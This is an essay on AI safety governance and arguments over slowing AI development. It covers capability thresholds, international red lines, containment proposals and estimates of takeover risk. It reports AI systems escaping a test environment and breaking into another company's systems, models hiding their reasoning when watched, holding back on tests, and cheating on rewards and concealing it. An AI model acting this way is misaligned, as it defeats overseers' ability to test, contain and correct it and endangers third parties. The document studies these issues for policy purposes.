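A law could require developers to test whether a model can break into computer networks without human help. Regulators might build 20 practice networks that resemble those of hospitals and water companies, and decide that a model able to break into 10 of them is too dangerous to release. Because tests miss things, they would set a warning level much lower, at 4.

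A company's spring model breaks into one network. The company files the result and sells the model as usual. Its autumn model breaks into five, so the law now requires the company to stop training it, keep it on isolated machines and submit a safety case. The company argues that its monitoring software will block any attack. Independent experts try 50 times to get an attack past the software and succeed twice, so the regulator refuses permission until the company fixes the fault.

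The strict requirements would never have taken effect if no model had broken into more than one network. The authors think this makes such rules politically feasible, since legislators who expect slow progress give up little by voting for them and those who expect fast progress get protection.

The example also shows how the method can fail. The spring model might have recognised the test and held back, or its score might have risen from 1 to 6 when customers gave it better tools. The gap between 4 and 10 is a guess about how much the tests miss. A model could also escape from the practice networks and attack real ones before anyone recorded a score.

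### How much agreement the plan has behind it

The consensus paper's abstract states that researchers lack consensus about how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them. The paper therefore reflects agreement among 25 people who chose to write together. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) defines scientific consensus more strictly, as general agreement among a field's experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. Agreement on a plan with so many untested parts does not meet that standard.

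Bengio has acknowledged that AI researchers have less consensus to offer governments than climate scientists do, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* reports that, on another occasion, he and a fellow speaker described a missing layer between scientific evidence and legislation. They proposed that scientists set out possible policies and leave the choice to politicians. The Science article goes further and recommends particular policies.

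People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can still agree on rules that take effect only when a capability appears. Such rules help less when researchers disagree about what the danger is. Regulators can test for hacking because they know what a successful break-in looks like. A test for a tendency to seek power would be much harder to write, and a researcher who thinks no such tendency exists would object to funding the test.

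### The dialogues with Chinese scientists

Much of the plan took shape in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded in October 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists eight of the *Science* article's 25 authors as signatories at the first two meetings, both held before the article came out. The authors had consulted some of their sources by September 2023, so work on the article probably overlapped with the first dialogue. The dialogues and the article should therefore not count as two independent endorsements of the same plan.

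The first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, produced a statement that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Its signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, track AI incidents and require independent audits. If a system crossed certain lines, its operators would have to shut down every copy of it immediately. The signatories also asked leading developers for the same one-third share of research spending.

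The second, in Beijing in March 2024, named the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
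- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines

The other four bans depend on the ban on deception, because inspectors cannot enforce them against a system that hides what it can do. The signatories also proposed that countries have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met a common standard. They thought that research and regulation together "could mitigate most of the risks from AI". Bengio was more cautious about the science. In DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), he warned that nobody yet knew how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across intellectual work, safe. He asked for "both scientific and political solutions".

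The group turned to enforcement in Venice in September 2024. Gardels printed its three recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories wanted an international body to bring national safety authorities together, early-warning thresholds set below the red lines, and research on how one state could verify another's claims about its AI without learning that state's secrets. Possible verification methods include audits, software records and mechanisms built into the chips. Monitoring would continue after release, because systems that interact with people and other AI may fail in ways that earlier tests would not reveal.

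Gardels compared the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 and helped bring about several arms control treaties. The comparison is encouraging, but verification was easier during the Cold War. Other countries can detect the tremors and fallout from a large nuclear test, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one training a harmless one. Gardels also described the scientists as disinterested, which fits some of them better than others. The signatories in Beijing included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies that develop AI, and a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice.

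By the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the participants had come to treat deception as a present problem. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, reports their statement that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for systems designed to be safe from the beginning. In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao said that people everywhere could live better lives as long as safety governance was done well. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that participants at the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, signed a declaration on losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

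The dialogues are good evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific rules, but much weaker evidence that their governments would. The organisers report that Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the red lines in Beijing, but the officials did not commit to anything by doing so, and the account comes from the people who proposed the red lines.

In September 2025, a broader group of more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not list the lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted little practical effect, mainly because the American government opposed international regulation. Russell, one of the signatories, compared AI developers with the builders of nuclear plants. In a report reposted by The Verge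 Today, he said the developers could comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe".

### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis made a similar proposal, which would regulate the company he heads. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight.

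The body would choose tests of general ability, and any model from any country that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the reviews proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass one before its developer could offer it in the United States. Testers would look for skill at hacking, help with biological weapons, and attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every three months, and eventually write their own and keep them secret from developers, so that companies could not train their models to pass.

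Hassabis proposes an institution that could begin work without waiting for a law. He accepts that it might have to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, a power that is central to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A month earlier, according to Stanford GSB (2026), he had worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI laboratories and asked for regulation that could keep pace. He is confident that people can solve the technical problems, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he thinks they are not doing now.

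Hassabis's plan is weaker than the one in *Science* in an important way. The *Science* paper calls for auditors to be present from the start of development, and its authors had warned governments not to settle for evaluations shortly before release. A 30-day review would come too late to prevent harm from a model that its developer was still testing or using internally. Hassabis also relies on testers to find dangers, while the paper would require developers to prove that their plans are safe.

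Because industry would provide most of the money, the body might also become too close to the companies it supervises. Hassabis would exempt models that score below the threshold, such as those from start-ups or universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggested that this avoided the accusation that large companies want rules to hold back smaller rivals. The exemption would not stop large companies from influencing their own tests. To address that danger, Hassabis proposes a board with independent experts and, later, secret tests. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* doubted that foreign companies would submit to an American body, since the only incentive Hassabis offered was access to the American market. China had recently called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

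### The containment letter of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* described this as the first of a growing number of similar disclosures. The test itself caused the harm, so a review before release would not have prevented it.

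On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on the risks of advanced AI. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want developers to keep frontier models under independent oversight and, at first, on machines with no connection to outside networks. An international body would set containment standards and keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. The signatories want organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment immediately. Six large technology companies had just made voluntary promises in an accord at the White House, but the signatories consider such promises inadequate. David Lie of the University of Toronto told BetaKit that he and the other drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security.

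The letter adds protection while a developer is still finding out what a model can do. Its request is also easier to carry out than most of the Science plan, because engineers already know how to disconnect a computer, but nobody knows how to read a large model's intentions. A registry would let laboratories learn from each other's mistakes and give governments a record that does not depend on what companies choose to announce.

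The incidents are ambiguous evidence of how hard AI is to control. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reported that the signatories themselves described some of them as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger barriers could have prevented. LeCun, who did not sign, also blames engineering failures. The Hugging Face incident shows that a capable model can escape a badly built enclosure, but not whether it could escape a good one. Containment standards make sense whether the incidents reflect poor engineering or the difficulty of controlling AI.

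But they cannot be a complete answer, because customers want AI that can search the internet and operate other programs. Somebody eventually has to decide when a model is safe to connect, and that decision requires the tests and safety cases that the Science paper called for.

### Evidence and analogy

The claim of rapid progress rests on measurements, but one of them is narrow. Bengio and his colleagues write that algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the study they cite covers only computer vision, one branch of AI. Experiments support the claim that AI systems can acquire unintended goals, and the Shanghai statement and the incidents of 2026 suggest that this support grew after 2024. When they wrote the Science article, Bengio and his colleagues could still describe current systems as having limited autonomy.

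There is less evidence that people would be unable to stop such a system. The authors cite computer worms, which have spread and avoided detection for decades. Worms show that software can be hard to remove, but they don't plan or respond to people trying to remove them, so they are a poor guide to how a conflict with an advanced AI would go. For this part of the argument, the authors rely mainly on reasoning about what a capable system could do.

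The article's argument that regulation would work rests mostly on analogy. It gives no source for its statement that oversight of medicines, finance and nuclear energy has been effective. Finance is an awkward example, since its regulators failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. For safety cases, the article cites guidance documents on air navigation, medical devices and defence software. These show that regulators ask for safety cases, but the article doesn't estimate how many accidents the practice has prevented.

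Each comparison holds up to a point. Medicines regulators require a company to test a drug on people before selling it, which supports the idea that AI developers should supply proof of safety. But an AI system, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested. Nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond to a fault because they understand the physics, whereas AI developers cannot yet explain much of what happens inside their models. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practices afterwards. The proposed incident registry would copy this method and should work well for small and moderate failures, but it offers little protection against a disaster so large that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

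The authors acknowledge some of these differences. They warn that advanced AI could act independently, improve explosively, behave like an adversary and cause irreversible damage. These dangers are good reasons to regulate AI more strictly than aircraft, but they also make the success of aviation regulation weaker evidence that AI regulation will work. The case for trying does not require a perfect analogy, since registering models and reporting incidents would be useful even if the larger plan failed.

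### Whether regulation can arrive in time

The growth rates in the Science article allow a rough estimate of how much warning a threshold would give. If spending triples in a year, chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective and algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient, the effective computing power behind the leading models grows about 10.5-fold (3 × 1.4 × 2.5). Suppose regulators expect a dangerous ability at a certain level of computing power and set their warning at one tenth of it. The warning time in years is log *m* ÷ log *g*, where *m* is the safety margin (here 10) and *g* is the yearly growth, so they have just under a year. If AI begins to speed up its own development and growth reaches a hundredfold a year, the same margin gives six months. The real interval could be shorter, because abilities do not follow computing power this neatly and, as the article notes, some appear without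 warning.

No legislature can be relied on to draft, debate and pass a major law in six months. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. Parliaments would have to create the powers before the warning came, as the authors recommend, so that regulators would only have to apply them. But many politicians would not be persuaded that they need the powers until the warning came.

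A law prepared in advance would work only if the tests caught a dangerous ability while the model was still contained, and if the regulator had staff who could tell a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one. The law would also have to bind every leading developer, since a company that waits for approval may lose its position to one that does not. If the leading developers are in both the United States and China, binding them all would require either an agreement between the two governments or pressure through market access, and a way to check that both sides comply.

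The record so far gives some reason for doubt. In October 2023, the scientists at Ditchley Park asked governments to track AI incidents, and three years later 400 scientists were still asking for an international registry.

The technical research would also have to succeed in time, because a developer cannot prove a system safe with methods that do not exist. Until it does, a regulator who strictly applied Russell's rule might have to refuse every application to build a sufficiently advanced system, which would have the same effect as a moratorium. The Science paper allows for that possibility, stating that "extreme governance measures would be needed" to keep competing companies from cutting corners if ensuring safety remains too difficult.

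## The case that preparation fails unless development slows

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors conceded in *Science* that technical research might not solve the safety problems in time. Some scientists think it probably won't at the present pace. They want much of the same research and regulation, but they expect companies to build systems that nobody can control before either is ready. They conclude that development has to slow down or stop.

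Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguished three abilities that safe development needs. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. The *Science* plan relies mainly on safety progress and risk evaluation, and keeps restraint in reserve. People who want a slowdown think safety progress and risk evaluation are already falling behind, and that restraint therefore has to come first.

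### Why preparation might come too late

Nobody has a proven method for controlling a system more intelligent than its makers. Developers made today's chatbots usable through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a program too long for anyone to check, reviewers can only reward what looks right, and the model may learn to produce work that looks right even when it is wrong.

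Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, expects it to "break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit looking for a replacement, and puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than 50. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

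Developers may also fail to notice that a method has broken down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests on OpenAI's model Astra. Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but the company still released it in September 2026.

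Meanwhile, AI systems are quickly becoming more capable. In November 2026 Christiano cited a set of freelance jobs, each about ten hours long, that the Center for AI Safety uses to test AI. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems now did around 40 percent of them acceptably, up from under 2 percent a year earlier. Safety research has no comparable score, so the claim that it is falling behind depends partly on judgement. That judgement is reasonable if developers cannot tell whether their newest model is safe.

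Some researchers hope to close the gap by having AI do the alignment research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, would welcome help from AI but regards full automation of this research as a contradiction in terms. People would still have to build the system that takes over the research, and they would have to get that last piece of alignment work right without the system's help.

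Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, could shorten the time left to prepare. A regulator who now has a year between a warning sign and a dangerous model might then have only weeks.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the most careful account of this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They published it on 28 September and wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Seven of them had also written the *Science* article. Another author is Horvitz, whose panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2009. His co-authorship is better evidence of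 a change of mind than his signature on the extinction statement, because this time he put his name to the reasoning.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software improvements because a company can deploy a better program immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. They cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

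They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI took no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They say this figure could be ten times too high or too low.

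Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is

*c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

where *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much additional labour adds to progress, and *β* measures how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if their ratio, *r* = *λ* ÷ *β*, is above 1. Below 1, progress fades.

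Averages from three branches of AI research give *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation leaves out a lot. It starts from full automation, which nobody has reached, and it ignores shortages of data and computing power. For two of the three branches, the range of plausible values for *r* extends below 1. The figures also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may really have come from hardware, which would make the true *r* lower. But the figures mostly omit improvements made after a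 model's initial training, and including those would make *r* higher. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether a lack of computing power would prevent an explosion, and no direct evidence on the effect of slow processes such as training runs.

Their conclusion is that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence, not that it is certain. They ask governments to do three things:

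- obtain reliable data on how far companies have automated AI research, through mandatory reports and perhaps inspectors inside the companies
- develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion
- prepare emergency plans, defences against misuse, and safeguards against anyone using AI to seize power

**Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare the means to slow AI development, but do not ask for a slowdown now.** Their options include limits on how much a company's AI may improve in a given period, tools for verifying future agreements, and the ability to pause particular work in a data centre. They also warn that delay has drawbacks, and that a government could misuse these powers by slowing every company except a favourite. The paper supports a premise of the case for slowing down, since it gives reasons to think that the time to react could be very short, but it is a misreading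 to cite it as a demand by Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki for an immediate slowdown.

### Slowing down, prohibition and rejecting present methods

People who accept these premises draw different conclusions. The mildest is pacing, which means deliberately and verifiably slowing AI development without fully halting it. Amodei called for it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that risk prevention needs time to catch up. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in two or three years. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he says governments should ideally have slowed the race already and should do so now. During a slowdown, people could keep using existing products, such as today's chatbots, while companies delayed more powerful ones.

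Slowing development gains time, but nobody knows how much time safety research needs. If it needs fifteen years and a slowdown provides three, the slowdown only delays the danger. The 2025 superintelligence statement therefore called for a prohibition that would last until a condition was met, rather than until a set date. Its signatories argue that a loss of control could be permanent, so a system must be proven safe before it is built.

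It is hard to say what would count as proof. At a meeting held by the safety non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for starting recursive self-improvement. One person withdrew because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others' suggestions included fixing security holes in computers, understanding how to align far more advanced systems, and requiring that the AI not send out space probes and take over most of the universe.

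Conitzer thought the group disagreed because its members were imagining different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI, others AI that ran factories and robots, and others AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. The group was sceptical of self-improvement from the start, so it may have asked for more than a typical group of researchers would. Still, a prohibition that ends once experts agree on safety could last a very long time if they cannot agree on what they are trying to prevent.

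Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, because training shapes how a system behaves without letting its developers choose its goals. Conitzer quotes a passage from the book's fictional takeover in which the AI's thoughts drift into a kind of language whose content differs from human thought, so guardrails that look for dangerous thoughts fail to recognise them.

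The three positions would differ if a company applied to build a superintelligence and submitted years of good test results. A regulator who believed in pacing might approve the project on a slower schedule. A regulator enforcing the prohibition would ask whether the scientific community accepted the results as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse, because a system trained in the usual way could pass the tests and still have goals its developers did not intend.

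Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion requires the most evidence, because they have to show that present methods would give a superintelligence fatal aims every time and that people could never stop it. The cheating and deception seen in current models suggest that unwanted aims are common, but not that they always lead to disaster. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, takes the danger very seriously but lists several ways in which an AI's attempt to seize control might end before it succeeded. The AI might stop once it had obtained its reward, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. A government could reasonably prohibit superintelligence because of a much smaller chance of extinction, so the argument for prohibition doesn't depend on extinction being certain.

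### Hinton's statements since he left Google

Hinton's well-known probability estimates come from interviews and talks, and often reach readers second-hand. Neither the extinction statement he signed in May 2023, after leaving Google, nor the *Science* article he co-wrote a year later contains a probability.

At a public interview in July 2025, he estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In September 2026, The Korea Times' opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) attributed to him an estimate of 10 to 20 percent over 30 years. In November, Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) repeated the 10 to 20 percent figure without giving a time frame.

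| Where it appeared | Probability | Event, as reported | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Next 20 years |
| The Korea Times, September 2026 | 10 to 20% | Advanced AI could end humanity | Next 30 years |
| Freedom Bunker, November 2026 | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity by escaping human control | None given |

These figures refer to different events, so they do not form a series. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would count only in the July 2025 row. A plague that a terrorist designed with AI might end humanity without any AI escaping human control. The wording also comes from other people's summaries of Hinton, where a small change can alter what he appears to have predicted.

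The estimates also cover different periods, which makes them harder to compare. If the risk were the same every year, 20 percent over 20 years would be about 1.1 percent a year, and 10 to 20 percent over 30 years would be between 0.35 and 0.74 percent a year. A reader who sorted the rows by publication date might conclude that Hinton had become less worried, but newspapers have not repeated his estimates in the order he made them.

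Hinton sounded more alarmed in November 2026. Two days before he was due to speak to European Union leaders in Dublin, he said he had been telling people that AI might become more intelligent than they are within ten years. Freedom Bunker quoted him as saying that Christiano had since told him it might happen in the next 18 months, "and that's terrifying". This can't be added to the table because it is about when AI will surpass people, not whether it will kill them. The 18-month forecast is also Christiano's, so counting it as a second opinion from Hinton would count one judgement twice.

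### Christiano's lectures in Toronto

Christiano, introduced by Hinton, spoke at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety, on 9, 10 and 11 November 2026. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, two months earlier, but he spoke for himself. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

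Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. Readers therefore cannot compare his figures directly with estimates of the chance of extinction.

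Christiano began with what companies reward. They train models to get high scores, and some models learn to do so by cheating. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for information that might help them in a hacking test. They also took over the computers running the test. Christiano sees most of the steps of an attempted takeover in this incident. The agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not seeking wider control, but he thinks more capable systems might do both.

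Zvi agrees that such an incident could grow out of control, but suspects that many people doubt it. Their doubt is reasonable, because the agents had a narrow goal and people eventually contained them. The incident shows that training can produce systems that break rules to reach a goal, but not that a system would choose a goal as large as controlling a government or succeed in reaching it.

In the second lecture, Christiano explained why the danger might be close. He argued that AI had made more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and that machine learning resembles mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. But companies are also investing much more in automating it. He thought there might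 be billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best people at everything.

Christiano attached conditions to his estimates that are easy to overlook. He said nobody has a quantitative model of AI takeover, or a set of similar past events, from which to calculate a probability. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thought the chance of takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped for a much lower figure because he did not expect them to go that fast, but he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government action. Introducing the lectures, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%", which treats Christiano's figure for the fastest possible development as the starting point.

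Christiano's estimates for shorter periods also rose during the autumn. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He called these figures, which Infobae took from Gizmodo, personal judgements. On a podcast in November he said that the risk over the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly more than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives a single number, although Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude.

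To explain the increase, he cited the advances in mathematics and data from Anthropic and the evaluation group METR that were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled within a year. METR's researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic examining private records but could not publish them, so outsiders have to take much of this evidence on trust.

Christiano wants to slow development now by having the companies stop work on better algorithms until they have the security and the means of assessing risk that they would need to stop safely later. He wants them to stop before they build a dangerously capable model because a foreign intelligence service or a less careful rival might steal it, and holding it back would then achieve nothing. He expects that the companies could not protect such a model today. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns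 of catastrophic risks* that Christiano had written in September that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment.

That warning is also conditional. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years, and that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it acted well.

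### Would a slowdown only help rivals?

The most common objection to a slowdown is that careless developers would overtake careful ones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. AI companies face the same competitive pressure from one another. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

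Many people describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tested this description with a simple game. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, the damage doubles in one version of the game. In the other version it stays at *r*, because self-improving AI either destroys everything or is harmless, whoever builds it.

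The table shows the result for one player. The other player's results mirror these.

| | *r* = 1/4, damage adds up | *r* = 3/4, damage adds up | *r* = 3/2, damage adds up | *r* = 3/2, damage does not add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this player starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

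If damage adds up, starting changes a player's result by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does. Both players will therefore start if *r* is below 1, but the race leaves both worse off if *r* is above one half, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only between those values. The race benefits both players when *r* is below one half. If *r* is above 1, a player does worse by starting even if the rival is certain to start, and the objection about rivals fails completely.

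The last column is closer to what people usually mean when they say the other side will do it anyway. A player should hold back if the rival does, but if the rival starts, the damage is done and the player may as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one does, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He suspects that AI developers might end up with the worse outcome out of habit, because everybody pressed ahead when the risks were smaller.

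An agreement in a Prisoner's Dilemma needs penalties because each side gains by cheating, but trustworthy information might be enough in the flammable house, where each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it is confident that the other will. Irving is encouraged because he thinks fewer than ten people might have to agree, mostly the heads of the laboratories and the leaders of a few countries.

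In the model, however, both players believe that *r* has the same value. If Washington thought it was 3/2 and Beijing thought it was 1/4, Beijing would start, and in the last column Washington would follow. Answering the objection about rivals therefore requires persuading them of the danger, which the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists have only begun to do.

### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

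An agreement that nobody can check would restrain only those who choose to comply. A software-driven intelligence explosion could run on chips that a company already owns, so counting new chips would not reveal it. The algorithm work that Christiano wants to stop may be especially easy to hide.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that new ideas have to be tested, and that large tests use data centres, which inspectors can find. Chan and colleagues propose more oversight of the data centres that do automated AI research. They also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, as the United States does with nuclear power plants and banks. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn things from private records that they could not learn otherwise, but it required Anthropic's consent, which a government that meant to cheat would not give.

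The Korea Times proposed slowing down first to gain time to build a verification system. That would work between parties who already trust each other, but the United States and China could not check on each other during the first months of the slowdown. If AI could compress years of progress into months, even a brief period of secret work might be decisive. Verification therefore has to be strictest when a slowdown is most urgent, which is a good reason to develop it before anyone needs it. The objection is weaker against a slowdown among American companies, because their government could send in inspectors by law.

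### Estimates without a model

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, called a 10 percent estimate from Hinton "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Christiano largely concedes the same about his own figures. Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade is also a personal judgement. Several such judgements close to 10 percent don't confirm one another if the people who made them read the same papers and attend the same meetings.

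Interests may also affect the estimates. According to Infobae, Gizmodo pointed out that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, but thought it cynical to consider only that. Christiano's interests are mixed, since he runs a safety organisation but also helps oversee a company whose work he wants to interrupt.

The usual reply is that people often have to act on subjective probabilities. A government has to decide how large an army to keep, even though it cannot calculate the chance of a war from a formula. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is close to zero is also making a judgement without a model. In Conitzer's game, a decision-maker only has to judge whether the expected damage is larger than the benefit, which does not require an exact figure.

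But people can disagree even about that. A patient who hopes that AI will find a cure for their illness loses more from a delay than a healthy person, and a small enough risk would justify going ahead. Subjective estimates can support modest precautions, such as collecting data and preparing inspections, much more easily than a long prohibition. Without relying on a numerical estimate, Conitzer argues that nobody can assert that recursive self-improvement is safe while people do not understand its risks, which is a reason to wait if the burden of proof lies with the developers.

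## The scientists who reject or reframe the warning

Many scientists reject or reframe the warnings, for different reasons. Yann LeCun thinks that engineers can make AI safe much as they made aircraft safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly enough for existing institutions to cope. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell object that the warnings neglect people whom AI already harms. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, suspects that companies use the warnings to get rules that favor them. Someone can hold one of these views and reject the rest. For instance, Mitchell's objection is a reason to regulate AI companies more, while Ng's is a reason to distrust new regulation.

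### Safety as ordinary engineering

LeCun has left Meta for his own new company, AMI Labs. He argues that making large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, even larger will not produce human-level intelligence. They learn by predicting the next fragment of text, which he says leaves them without a working model of the physical world and unable to plan reliably. He thinks human-level intelligence will need a different design, which he sketched in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Machines built this way would predict the results of possible actions and choose the one that best met objectives their designers had fixed. Those objectives could include limits on harming people. Because nobody has built such a machine, he considers it premature to regulate the research, and he expects engineers to find and repair the machines' faults as they develop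 them.

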